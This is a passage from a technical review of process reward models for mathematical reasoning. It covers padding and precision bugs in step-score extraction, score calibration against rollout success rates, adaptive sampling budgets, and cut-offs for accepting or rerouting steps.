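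A missing or mishandled mask is therefore a likely cause of the noise in *TRIM*, though this is only an inference. The mistake is easy to make because generating text requires padding on the opposite side from the one recommended for this PRM. A generator adds new tokens at the right-hand end of each row, so filler has to go on the left. Hugging Face's transformers library pads on the right by default, but a code change titled *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline* makes the text-generation tool switch to left padding automatically. A developer who reuses generation settings for scoring could unintentionally pad on the wrong side. The model card for another mathematics PRM, Yingqian's *dream prm math 7b*, avoids this by explicitly setting the side to "right" before scoring.

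### How Qwen's code finds the step scores

Qwen's model card for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B includes a short program that scores one solution without passing the model an attention mask. This is harmless for a single solution, which has no padding, and would also be harmless for a batch padded on the right. But if someone extended the program to batches padded on the left and still passed no mask, the model would process the padding as text.

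The model produces two raw numbers, called logits, at every token, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities for a negative and a positive class. The program then has to pick out the probabilities at the step markers. It does so in three stages:

1. It multiplies the probabilities at each marker by 1 and those at all other tokens by 0.
2. It discards every zero and joins the remaining numbers into one list.
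3. It cuts the list into pairs and takes the second number of each pair, the positive probability, as the step score.

Left padding would not make the program read the wrong token, because it looks for the markers rather than fixed columns. A program that worked out the columns before padding would read the wrong token. In the small batch above, it would look for B's score in column 3 and find the question there. The model computes probabilities at that token too, so the program would still return a number.

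The second stage has a weakness of its own. It assumes that a zero always means "not a marker", but a very small probability at a marker can also round to zero. The following is reasoning from the code, not a failure that anyone has reported. Qwen's example is the flamingo problem, and the four scores are 1.0, 0.190, 0.977 and 1.0. The negative probabilities at steps 1 and 4 must be tiny. If one of them became exactly zero, seven numbers would remain. Seven numbers cannot form pairs, so the program would stop with an error. If both became zero, six would remain, and the program would carry on with the wrong pairs:

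| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative probability | about 0 | 0.81 | 0.02 | about 0 |
| Positive probability (the correct score) | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Scores returned after losing two zeros | 0.81 | 0.02 | 1.00 | none |

The first two values returned are the negative probabilities of steps 2 and 3, and the third is the positive probability of step 4, but all three look like ordinary step scores. The minimum falls from 0.19 to 0.02, and step 3 appears to have a perfect score instead of 0.98.

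How likely this is depends on the number format. Qwen's code uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can represent values down to about $10^{-38}$. A probability reaches zero only if the two logits differ by nearly 90, which is improbable. In float16, another common format, values below about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ become zero, so a difference of about 17 is enough. Switching to float16 to suit older hardware would make the fault much more likely. Selecting the marker positions directly, regardless of their values, would remove the fault.

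### Batch size and precision

Similar faults had already appeared in scoring with RewardBench, a tool that measures how often a reward model prefers whichever of two replies a reference dataset marks as better. A user found that one model's agreement rate was 0.429, 0.476 and 0.480 with batch sizes of one, two and three, respectively. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes how the tool's developers investigated and found several causes.

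One test put five copies of the same text in a batch. A reward model based on DeBERTa, an older language model, scored them −1.98, −2.71, −2.59, −2.74 and −2.57, without any warning. Another reward model gave all five the same score, as it should. In other cases, the software cut off the end of long texts, including the token at which the model was supposed to produce its score. Wrong chat templates, which determine how the software marks the question and the reply, also added variation.

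The developers turned off truncation and switched to left padding. With these changes and the correct template, the model from the original complaint scored between 0.452 and 0.461 at four batch sizes. Interconnects still puts the expected error at 1% to 3% for most results. Left padding caused the trouble in *TRIM*, but here it makes the score easier to read. These reward models give one score per text, which the library's standard code reads from the last real token, and left padding puts that token at the end of every row. Which side to pad depends on where the code reads the score and how it treats padding.

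Even when the scoring setup works correctly, scores can vary slightly with batch size, because a computer rounds after each addition and changing the batch size can change the order in which it adds. Pulipaka, Katta and Peddireddy (2026), in *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?*, measured this effect with 32-bit numbers. Scores from batches of one and eight were identical on a CPU and differed by at most 0.0016 on a GPU. One of their two reward models was a DeBERTa model, so that design does not inevitably produce the large differences seen in the RewardBench case. However, neither model was a PRM, and both read text in both directions.

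Lower precision makes the differences larger. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Output inconsistency when using LLM batch inference compared to single input*, a user of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct got different logits for the same text alone and in a batch. A reply says that this happens in formats below 32 bits and is most noticeable in bfloat16. This evidence is anecdotal, but bfloat16 is coarse. Between 0.5 and 1, its neighbouring values are about 0.004 apart, and any score above roughly 0.998 rounds to 1. Two steps with scores of 0.9985 and 0.99999 would tie, and their order in the program's list could decide which one it keeps.

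### Separating the scores from the choice

A system may pick a different solution even when the PRM's scores have not changed. In *StrictPRMBench*, Pengfei Zheng (2026) distinguishes the scorer (here the PRM) from the aggregation rule, which combines the step scores, and the selector, which picks the solution with the highest result. To isolate the aggregation rule, Zheng kept the candidate solutions and their step scores fixed and compared the product with the geometric mean, which for $T$ steps is the $T$-th root of the product. The two rules rank solutions of equal length identically, but the geometric mean largely corrects for the product's tendency to fall as solutions get longer. For scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, the product is 0.454 and the geometric mean is 0.821. Deleting the third step raises the product by 43% and the geometric mean by only 5%, even if the argument needed that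 step.

Zheng used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to choose among 32 solutions to each problem:

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 500 | 500 |
| Rules chose different solutions | 121 | 216 |
| Both choices had the right answer | 107 | 149 |
| Only the product's choice was right | 3 | 8 |
| Only the geometric mean's choice was right | 3 | 5 |
| Total right, product / geometric mean | 447 / 447 | 372 / 369 |

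Changing only the rule changed the chosen solution for 24% of the grade-school problems and 43% of the competition problems. But it changed whether the answer was right for only 6 and 13 problems respectively, and those changes nearly cancelled out, so the switch would be hard to detect from accuracy. It would matter little for a system that returns only a final answer, but a system that shows its reasoning to users, or trains on that reasoning, would often end up with different text.

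In a stress test, Zheng deleted one necessary step from a solution, had the PRM score the shortened version, and swapped it for another candidate in the pool. Across seven scoring models and two problem sets, selection by the product of step scores changed more often than selection by their geometric mean in all 14 combinations, by an average of 9.6 percentage points. For Qwen's PRM, the differences were 0.7 and 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Multiplying step scores favours solutions with missing steps, whichever PRM is used, but a good PRM can offset this by giving lower scores to the steps that relied on the missing one.

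Step scores from the same model can also be defined in different ways. Implicit PRMs derive scores by comparing the probabilities that a trained model and a reference model assign to each token. One convention sums these comparisons over the whole prefix, and another sums them over only the current step. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) applied both to the same models and found that the current-step version consistently had the higher F1 on ProcessBench. Two published results for one model may therefore differ only because they use different scoring conventions.

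### Checks that catch these faults

The most useful check for padding errors is to score a short solution alone and again in a batch with a much longer one, then compare the scores step by step. A bug report about Google's Gemma 4 12B, *MAJOR issues with parallel generation and left-padding*, includes a script that makes this kind of comparison for a text generator and prints the largest change in the logits and whether the model's top choice has changed. For a PRM, it makes sense to run the test with padding on each side and repeat it with 32-bit numbers. Rounding differences should then nearly vanish, so a large gap suggests a fault in the mask, the positions or the extraction code.

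Other faults require different tests. Scoring five identical copies in a batch would have exposed the DeBERTa problem, but it doesn't test padding because the copies all have the same length. Comparing the number of scores with the number of steps would catch the silent mispairing in Qwen's extraction method. Adding a sentence to the end of a solution should leave the scores of all earlier steps unchanged, apart from rounding, if attention is causal and the code reads the right tokens. Running the flamingo example and comparing the output with the published scores tests the template and the markers, but not the padding, because the example contains only one solution.

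Without such tests, these faults are easy to miss. Softmax turns any pair of finite logits into two probabilities that add up to 1, so even a score read from the wrong token lies between 0 and 1. Since most steps in a typical solution are right, a list of mostly high scores with a few low ones looks normal. Averages can also hide the problem. In one RewardBench comparison made before the fixes, raising the batch size from one to five changed the mean score of the preferred replies by less than 0.001 and the mean score of the rejected replies by about the same amount, but agreement rose from 0.431 to 0.477. A learned policy can partly compensate for the fault, as in *TRIM*, which makes it even harder to notice. It is therefore safer to run the checks before training a policy on the scores, and again after any change to the model, software library, number format or batch size.

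## Inflated success probabilities and adaptive sampling

A system that gives harder problems more attempts needs an estimate of how likely the generator is to solve each one. To test whether PRM scores, which already lie between 0 and 1, could serve as that estimate, Park and colleagues compared them with success rates measured by rollouts. The scores were usually too high, often by so much that an attempt budget based on them was useless.

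### Scores compared with measured success rates

Park and colleagues had six generators with 1 to 8 billion parameters each write eight solutions per problem for MATH500 and for 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. They measured the success rate of every prefix with eight rollouts from the same generator, and defined the PRM's error as its score minus that rate.

Eight rollouts give only a rough success rate, but this matters little here. Even for a perfect predictor, the rollouts would add an expected squared error of $p(1-p)/8$, which is at most 0.031. The Brier scores for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the main PRM in the study, ran from 0.10 to 0.41. Its calibration errors were as follows ("R1" marks models distilled from DeepSeek-R1):

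| Generator | MATH500: right per attempt | MATH500: ECE | AIME: right per attempt | AIME: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.279 | 0.4% | 0.236 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.237 | 2.7% | 0.284 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.155 | 9.3% | 0.401 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.098 | 8.9% | 0.355 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.131 | 7.8% | 0.476 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.110 | 14.1% | 0.508 |

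Overestimates made up 71% to 92% of the squared error on MATH500 and at least 96% on AIME. Park and colleagues conclude that overestimation is worst for weak generators and hard problems. It is worse on hard problems for five of the six generators, but the claim about weak generators holds only on MATH500. The two Llama models have the largest errors there and the smallest on AIME. Ma and colleagues later measured the same generators and also found that the two R1 models had the largest errors on AIME. A likely reason for the AIME results is that each generator wrote its own prefixes. A very weak model makes mistakes that the PRM detects and scores low, while a stronger one writes plausible steps that still don't lead to the answer.

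The size of the errors is less certain than their direction. For Llama-3.2-1B on AIME, Ma and colleagues report an ECE of 0.575 for Qwen's PRM, more than twice the figure above, and 0.295 for Math-Shepherd's PRM. They also found ReasonEval-7B just as inflated as Qwen's PRM, at 0.579, although Park and colleagues had judged it fairly well calibrated. The figures are therefore comparable only within each paper.

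### From a success probability to a number of samples

Suppose a generator solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt. All $N$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. To have at least one right answer with probability $C$, the system needs

$$1-(1-p)^N \ge C, \qquad\text{so}\qquad (1-p)^N \le 1-C.$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $\log(1-p)$, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

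$$N \ge \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)},$$

rounded up to a whole number. This is the rule that Park and colleagues use for what they call instance-adaptive scaling.

With a target of $C = 0.95$ and a true $p$ of 0.2, the rule gives $2.996/0.223 = 13.4$, so the system needs 14 samples. If the PRM's estimate of $p$ is 0.6, the rule gives $2.996/0.916 = 3.3$ and the system draws 4. The chance that at least one of them is right is $1 - 0.8^4 = 59\%$.

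Overestimates do the most harm on hard problems. When $p$ is small, $N$ is roughly $3/p$ for a 95% target, so a score three times too high cuts the number of samples to a third. The same absolute error may change nothing when $p$ is large, because $N$ is two whether $p$ is 0.8 or 0.9.

The rule also assumes perfect selection. It makes the samples likely to include a right answer, but the system still has to choose that answer.

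### Why rescaling the scores falls short

The usual repair for an overconfident classifier is temperature scaling. It divides the difference between the PRM's logits for "good" and "bad" by a constant $T$, chosen on validation data:

$$r_T = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell_{\text{good}}-\ell_{\text{bad}}}{T}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A larger $T$ pulls every score towards 0.5, but none can cross it. If a prefix has a score of 0.9 and a true success probability of 0.05, no temperature brings the score below 0.5.

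Park and colleagues also tried two more flexible methods. Histogram binning replaces each score with the average success rate of its bin, and isotonic regression fits a rising step function from scores to success rates. Both can map a score of 0.9 to 0.05. But like any method that uses only the score, they treat a MATH prefix and an AIME prefix with the same score identically, so a correction fitted on MATH applies MATH success rates to AIME. These simple methods often helped with Llama-3.2-1B, whose chances of success the PRM overestimated almost everywhere, but they generally worked poorly on AIME.

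### Quantile regression

A better correction has to use more information than the score alone. Park and colleagues fine-tuned the PRM so that the correction could also depend on the kind of question and the position of the step. They trained it on 500 problems from the MATH training set, measuring success rates with rollouts as before. Because they trained only the output layer and small additions to some of the attention layers, the original score remains available alongside the corrected one. Their system uses the corrected score to set the budget and the original score to rank the solutions.

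They also changed what the model predicts. Ordinary training pushes a prediction towards the average success rate of the prefixes that look alike to the model, and that average is a poor basis for choosing how many samples to draw. Suppose half of these prefixes have a success probability of 0.1 and half have 0.5. The average is 0.3, which implies that 9 samples are enough for a 95% chance of at least one right answer. In fact, 9 samples give the easier prefixes a 99.8% chance and the harder ones only 61%. The overall chance is about 80%, which misses the target even though the estimate of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated.

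The remedy is to predict a low quantile, a value that the true success probability falls below only rarely. For a quantile level $\tau$, a prediction $r$ and a measured success rate $\tilde p$, the loss is

$$L_\tau(r,\tilde p) = \tau\,\max(0,\ \tilde p - r) + (1-\tau)\,\max(0,\ r-\tilde p).$$

At $\tau = 0.1$, predicting 0.1 too high gives a loss of 0.09, while predicting 0.1 too low gives a loss of 0.01. Because overestimates are penalized nine times as heavily, training pushes the prediction down. Raising $r$ slightly increases the loss at a rate of $1-\tau$ for each overestimated case and reduces it at a rate of $\tau$ for each underestimated case. These changes cancel when a share $\tau$ of the true values lies below $r$, so the prediction settles at the $\tau$-quantile. In the example above, the 10% quantile is 0.1, which calls for 29 samples. This meets the target for both kinds of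 prefix but takes over three times the compute.

The model predicts the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. Using the median as the estimate, Park and colleagues reduced the ECE for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME from 0.508 to 0.069, even though they trained only on MATH problems. The ECE for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME fell to 0.004, but Llama almost never succeeds there, so a predictor that always output zero would do about as well.

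They also prove that, with no cap on the number of samples and perfect selection, the chance of success is at least $C(1-\tilde\tau)$, where $\tilde\tau$ is at least as large as the chosen quantile level $\tau$. At $C = 0.99$ and $\tau = 0.1$, this lower bound is at most about 89%. The proof assumes that the test problems are statistically similar to the validation problems, so it doesn't cover validating on MATH and testing on AIME.

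### What adaptive sampling saved

In the best-of-N experiments, the system set $C$ at 0.99, used the 10% quantile and drew at most 64 samples. It chose the budget from the question alone, before the generator had written anything. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of samples in brackets:

| Problems and generator | 1 sample | 64 samples | Adaptive, raw scores | Adaptive, corrected scores |
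|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% (1.0) | 46.2% (41) |
| MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 46.7% (1.0) | 62.2% (23) |
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% (1.0) | 83.7% (15) |
| MATH500, R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% (1.0) | 85.7% (20) |
| AIME, Qwen2.5-7B | 8.9% | 11.7% | 9.2% (1.2) | 18.9% (58) |
| AIME, R1-Qwen-7B | 14.1% | 26.7% | 14.3% (1.2) | 18.0% (62) |

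With raw scores and a 99% target, the system drew an average of only 1.04 samples per question. The rule sets a budget of one sample only if the score is at least 0.99, so at least 96% of the MATH500 questions had such a score. The budget was the same for all six generators because the PRM scored only the question. The claim about weak generators is plainly right here, because when the starting score is close to 1 whichever model will answer, the overestimate is largest for the model least likely to succeed.

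With corrected scores, the system used 36% to 77% fewer samples than the fixed budget on MATH500 and lost 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points of accuracy across the six generators. It gave the easiest problems about a quarter as many samples as the hardest. On AIME it used at most 9% fewer samples, because it rated nearly every problem as hard enough for the full 64. The AIME accuracies are too noisy to interpret, because there are only 60 problems and accuracy rose for one of the two generators in the table and fell for the other, although both used nearly the full budget.

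These results don't show how much of the saving comes from adapting to each problem. Accuracy tends to rise quickly over the first few samples and slowly after that, so a fixed budget of 15 samples might also have come close to the accuracy of 64 for Qwen2.5-7B. Park and colleagues say they aim only to set the budget according to the estimated chance of success, not to outperform existing methods in every case.

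Their results with Math-Shepherd's PRM suggest caution here. With its raw scores, Qwen2.5-7B used an average of 5.5 samples on MATH500 and reached 84.4% accuracy, almost the same as with 64 samples (84.6%). With corrected scores, it used 6.7 samples and reached 83.5%. Correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 32.1% to 36.3%, but it also raised the average budget from 5.5 samples to 41. The poor results with raw scores from Qwen's PRM are therefore due in large part to a budget of one sample, which leaves nothing to select from.

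Larger budgets lowered accuracy with ReasonEval, whose choice among 64 solutions was worse than a single attempt. For R1-Qwen-7B on MATH500, adaptive sampling drew 4.9 samples with raw scores and reached 71.9% accuracy. With corrected scores, it drew 10.6 samples and served the stated target better, but accuracy fell to 70.2%. How well a PRM selects answers also depends on the subject. In *Give Up to Get More* (2026), a Qwen PRM had an AUROC of 0.88 on MATH500 but 0.59 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

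### Predicting a distribution instead of a number

Park and colleagues' method predicts quantiles only at levels fixed before training. It also predicts each one separately, so its 90% quantile can come out below its 50% quantile, which is impossible for a real distribution. Ma and colleagues avoid both problems with conditional optimal transport. Optimal transport maps one probability distribution onto another while minimizing a measure of how far the probability moves. For numbers on a line, with squared distance as that measure, the best map preserves their order, so the lowest value goes to the lowest and the median to the median. Such a map gives every quantile at once, and the quantiles cannot cross. The map is "conditional" because it also takes as input the PRM's hidden state, which is its internal representation of the prefix.

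With the whole distribution available, the system can choose the smallest $N$ for which the average chance of success reaches the target:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p_m)^N\right] \ge C,$$

where $p_1,\dots,p_M$ are evenly spaced quantiles. For the prefixes split between 0.1 and 0.5, this gives 22 samples, compared with 9 for the average and 29 for the low quantile. It meets the 95% target overall, with 90% on the harder half.

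The method worked better for some PRMs than for others. The table shows the average change in Brier score relative to the raw scores, over the same six generators. Negative numbers are improvements.

| PRM | Problems | Optimal transport | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | MATH500 | −43.6% | −24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | AIME | −65.9% | −46.9% |
| ReasonEval-7B | MATH500 | −18.0% | −21.4% |
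| ReasonEval-7B | AIME | −43.8% | −36.3% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | MATH500 | −5.8% | +15.8% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | AIME | +52.2% | +62.4% |

With Math-Shepherd's PRM, both corrections made the AIME estimates much worse. For R1-Qwen-7B, optimal transport raised the Brier score from 0.172 to 0.466. It also raised the Brier score on MATH500 from 0.143 to 0.216 for ReasonEval paired with Qwen2.5-7B. Ma and colleagues say that their method cannot recover good estimates from a PRM whose signals are unreliable, and that it is sensitive to differences between training and test problems. A map learned on MATH, where R1-Qwen-7B usually succeeds, may have produced estimates that were too high on AIME. Even in the favourable case of Qwen's PRM with R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, the calibration error was still large after correction, with the ECE falling from 0.770 to 0.423.

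The results also do not establish that optimal transport is better than the original quantile regression. The baseline in the table trains a single layer on stored hidden states, whereas Park and colleagues fine-tuned the PRM. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, the fine-tuned version cut the Brier score by 83%, compared with 58% for the baseline and 59% for optimal transport, but the starting scores differ too much for a firm ranking. The MATH500 figures also include problems used for training.

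BetaPRM, the model in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, builds uncertainty into the PRM from the start. Its training data record how many of 16 rollouts from each prefix succeeded. A standard PRM learns to reproduce the fraction, say 12/16, as if it were exact. BetaPRM instead predicts a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, and training rewards it for making the observed count likely. The distribution has a mean $\mu$, which serves as the step score, and a concentration $\kappa$, which is high when the model is confident. Its standard deviation is

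$$d = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

One way to use this is to score each step as $\mu - \lambda d$, where $\lambda$ controls the penalty for uncertainty. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a step with $\mu = 0.8$ has an adjusted score of 0.70 if $\kappa = 3$ ($d = 0.2$) and 0.775 if $\kappa = 63$ ($d = 0.05$). A step with $\mu = 0.75$ and low uncertainty would also score higher than the step with $\mu = 0.8$ and $\kappa = 3$.

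On four sets of problems with images, BetaPRM's best-of-16 accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher on average than a standard PRM's, depending on the base model. BetaPRM's selection rule subtracts a penalty for the share of steps whose $d$ exceeds a cut-off. The rule's two settings were chosen from a small grid. The standard PRM had no such tuning, so tuning may explain part of the smaller gains. The two kinds of PRM were about equally good at finding wrong steps.

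The uncertainty estimates also let the system stop sampling early. It draws four solutions and stops if the top solution's pessimistic score is higher than every other solution's optimistic score. Otherwise, it returns to a doubtful step in another promising solution and samples new continuations from there. This used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than always drawing 16 solutions and raised accuracy by about one point. A version with a standard PRM and no uncertainty estimate used even fewer tokens but lost accuracy. On MathVision, with one base model, that version scored 21.4% using 738,000 tokens, while BetaPRM scored 26.0% using 965,000.

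These experiments measure selection and compute use, but they do not test whether $\mu$ matches actual success rates. As Qiao and colleagues point out, BetaPRM also does not address a mismatch between the generator that produced the labels and the one now in use. It can therefore give a confident estimate that is accurate only for the generator that produced the labels.

### Correctness and success as separate targets

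Agnihotri and Kapoor obtained much smaller calibration errors with far less data, but they were measuring something else. They work at FuturixAI, which built their judge model. The judge reads a prefix and gives the probability that its last step is correct. They average its answers over both orders of the options and then apply a correction with two parameters:

$$r' = \sigma\bigl(a\,\text{logit}(r) + b\bigr).$$

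Setting $b = 0$ gives temperature scaling. A nonzero $b$ shifts all the scores up or down, so they can cross 0.5. With 100 labelled solutions from ProcessBench, the step-level ECE fell from 0.073 to 0.011.

The outcome here is a human judgment of whether the step is correct, not the success rate of rollouts. A step's correctness doesn't depend on which model continues from it, and the test solutions came from the same collection as the 100 labelled ones. Both conditions make a simple correction much more likely to work. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which had errors of up to 0.508 in the first table, reached an ECE of 0.012 on the same test with the same number of labels.

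Calling this PRM miscalibrated is therefore misleading unless one specifies which quantity its scores should match. Its developers trained it to recognise correct steps and did not fit it to any particular generator's success rate. A score of 0.99 for a question with no solution yet is reasonable as a measure of step correctness, since a solution with no steps contains no errors.

Its training labels also build in some inflation. As described earlier, Qwen's team labelled a step positive if at least one of eight rollouts succeeded and a judge model agreed. Leaving the judge aside, a PRM that learned these labels perfectly would output

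$$1-(1-p)^8.$$

This is 0.83 when $p$ is 0.2 and already above 0.99 when $p$ is 0.44. All success probabilities between 0.44 and 1 would fall in the top hundredth of the scale, where a small error in the score corresponds to a large error in $p$.

The criticism still applies to anyone who feeds the raw scores into the sampling rule, and to PRMs whose makers present the score as a chance of success. Scores that have been fitted to correctness can also lose their calibration on new problems. In a separate experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor had their judge assess final answers, after fitting the two parameters on answers of which 36% were right. On problems that a new generator mostly failed, the judge's average probability was 0.28, while the true accuracy was 0.17. On an easier set, its probabilities were slightly too low. Both errors would be expected if the correction had built in the success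 rate of the answers used to fit it. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, but had not yet tried it.

### Recalibrating for a new generator

Success probabilities need recalibration whenever the generator changes. On the same MATH500 questions, Park and colleagues' corrected budgets averaged 41 samples for Llama-3.2-1B and 15 for Qwen2.5-7B. The system set these budgets before either model had generated any text, so the difference can only come from the separate calibrations. Fine-tuning the generator or changing its sampling temperature could also change the success rates.

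Repeating the procedure for 500 problems, with eight solutions each, 20 steps per solution and eight rollouts per step, requires the generator to write 640,000 completions. Because these start partway through a solution, they amount to perhaps 320,000 full solutions. For Qwen2.5-7B, adaptive sampling generates about 49 fewer solutions per question than a fixed 64, so it would take roughly 6,500 questions to offset the computation used for calibration. A smaller calibration set would reduce that number but lose some accuracy.

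Qiao and colleagues try to avoid new rollouts. They train several PRMs, weight each by its expected reliability on the prefix, and then shift weight towards those with lower scores. This last step multiplies the weight of PRM $m$, which has score $r_m$, by $e^{-r_m/\beta}$, where the constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the shift. The shift counteracts overestimation, but it doesn't depend on the generator in use, so $\beta$ is the same whether the new generator is slightly weaker or far weaker. The combined score also can't fall below the lowest score in the group.

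Another option is to estimate difficulty from the generator's own answers. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) draws a few samples for each question, measures how much their final answers disagree, and converts the disagreement into a success probability. These samples also count in the final vote. The estimate adapts to the generator automatically and needs no PRM, but it will be too high when the generator keeps making the same mistake.

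## Fixed thresholds for accepting a step

Deciding whether to accept a step requires only that most right steps score above some cut-off and most wrong steps score below it. This is less demanding than setting a sampling budget, which requires a score that works as a probability. A PRM with inflated scores can therefore still be used to accept or reject steps if the developer puts the cut-off in the right place.

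### Choosing a cut-off for a generous scorer

In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a generator by reinforcement learning and use Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B just to find the first wrong step in each failed solution. The PRM outputs only a score for each step, so they treat the first step that scores below a cut-off as the first error and reward the steps before it.

They observed that this PRM tends to score steps highly, which makes 0.5 a lenient cut-off. To find a better one, they tried five values on the 1,700 ProcessBench solutions with wrong final answers, since the PRM only judges failed solutions during training. The table shows the percentage of solutions with each result:

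| Cut-off | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags the true first error | 61.3 | 63.7 | 63.1 | 63.2 | 58.5 |
| Flags an earlier step | 11.2 | 14.9 | 20.1 | 25.0 | 34.4 |
| Flags a later step | 14.6 | 12.0 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 4.5 |
| Flags nothing | 12.9 | 9.5 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 2.7 |

Liu and colleagues count only late flags as harmful, because at least one wrong step then earns a reward. When the flag is early, every rewarded step is still correct, and when the PRM flags nothing, the solution gets no extra reward. By this measure, the share of harmless results rises from 85.4% at a threshold of 0.5 to 92.7% at 0.8, the value they chose.

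The PRM's accuracy in locating the error hardly changes between thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8, and is highest at 0.6. The case for 0.8 therefore depends on early flags being safer than late ones. When a flag comes too early, the correct steps between it and the true error lose their reward and share the penalty for the failure. But ordinary training on final answers penalises every step of a failed solution, so an early flag loses only part of the improvement over such training.

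Flagging nothing is also harmful in a system that redoes low-scoring steps, so missed errors count along with late ones. Their combined share is 27.5% at a threshold of 0.5 and 11.8% at 0.8. The system's designers would also need to know how often the threshold flags flawless solutions, but they can't measure this on the sample because every solution in it failed.

The best cut-off would depend on the cost of each error even if the scores were perfectly calibrated. Suppose $r$ is the true probability that a step is right, accepting a wrong step costs $c_{\text{miss}}$, and flagging a right one costs $c_{\text{false}}$. Flagging is cheaper on average when

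$$r\,c_{\text{false}} < (1-r)\,c_{\text{miss}}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad r < \frac{c_{\text{miss}}}{c_{\text{miss}}+c_{\text{false}}}.$$

If missing an error is four times as bad as raising a false alarm, the cut-off should be 0.8. Liu and colleagues' choice therefore combines a correction for scores that are too high with a preference for flagging early, and their test does not separate the two.

Other PRMs have different best thresholds. *FreePRM* (2025), which trains a PRM without step labels, reports that F1 on ProcessBench was highest at a threshold of 0.9. As the threshold rose, accuracy on error-free solutions fell steadily, while accuracy on flawed ones rose and then dropped sharply. The drop makes sense because, with a very high threshold, the PRM flags a correct step before it reaches the error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* uses 0.5 for its own model.

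### How errors add up over a solution

Small error rates per step become large ones over a whole solution. If a PRM falsely rejects 5% of right steps and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one step of a correct ten-step solution is

$$1-0.95^{10} = 40\%.$$

Keeping this chance to 10% would require a false-reject rate of about 1% per step. In practice, the PRM's errors within a solution are often related. For example, unusual notation might lower the scores of all the steps that use it. The false rejects would then be concentrated in fewer solutions. In the extreme case, where the PRM flags either every step of a correct solution or none, it would flag only 5% of correct solutions.

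The harm depends on what the system does after it flags a step. A system that discards any solution with a flagged step would lose 40% of its correct ten-step solutions. One that redoes only the flagged steps would redo half a step per correct solution on average, which does little harm if the replacements are as good as the originals.

Many flags will be mistaken even when the PRM is fairly accurate, because right steps usually far outnumber wrong ones. Suppose 10% of steps are wrong, and the PRM catches 80% of those and flags 5% of the right steps. Out of 1,000 steps, it flags 80 of the 100 wrong ones and 45 of the 900 right ones. So 80 of the 125 flagged steps, or 64%, are really wrong. In general, if a share $w$ of steps is wrong, the PRM catches a share $d$ of them and it flags a share $f$ of the right ones, the proportion of flags that are correct is

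$$\frac{wd}{wd+(1-w)f}.$$

With the same PRM and cut-off, this proportion is 25% if only 2% of steps are wrong and 87% if 30% are.

Such a PRM can still be very useful. A generator that gets 10% of its steps wrong writes a flawless ten-step solution 35% of the time, again assuming independence. If a stronger model rewrites every flagged step correctly, the only errors left are the missed ones, which are 2% of all steps. The share of flawless solutions then rises to $0.98^{10} = 82\%$. A third of the rewrites are unnecessary, but their only downside is the extra computation.

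### Keeping draft steps that score well

*Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Liao et al., 2025) uses a fixed cut-off to divide the work between a small draft model and a large target model. This is a form of stepwise routing. The system keeps a draft step if its PRM score is at least $\delta$, and otherwise has the target model replace it before the draft model continues. In ordinary speculative decoding, the draft model proposes several tokens, and the target model checks them together and keeps those that fit its own probabilities. This preserves the target model's output distribution, but the target may reject good text merely because it would have written something else.

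Liao and colleagues prove that a sharp cut-off gives the highest expected PRM score when there is a limit on how often the system can use the target model. If the target's steps score $R$ on average, replacing a draft step with score $r$ gains $R-r$ on average, so the system should replace the lowest-scoring steps first. In a test with similar amounts of compute, the sharp cut-off was also more accurate than several smoother rules, and keeping steps at random was the least accurate.

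The proof has two limitations. It concerns the PRM's score rather than correctness, so it does not rule out accepting steps that wrongly score high. The best cut-off in the proof depends on the question and the steps so far, because $R$ does, but the experiments use the same $\delta$ everywhere.

On MATH500, with a 1.5-billion-parameter draft model and a 7-billion-parameter target, accuracy was 84.6% at a cut-off of 0.7, 83.6% at both 0.6 and 0.8, and 83.4% at 0.9. The draft model alone scored 73.8% and the target alone 83.2%. A higher cut-off sends more steps to the target, which uses more computation. At 0.7, the draft model handled 48% of the questions without help, including 84% of the easiest and 19% of the hardest. With a 7-billion-parameter draft model and a 72-billion-parameter target, the system scored 88.0%, against 85.6% for the target alone, and used nearly 4.4 times less computation,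 including the PRM's share.

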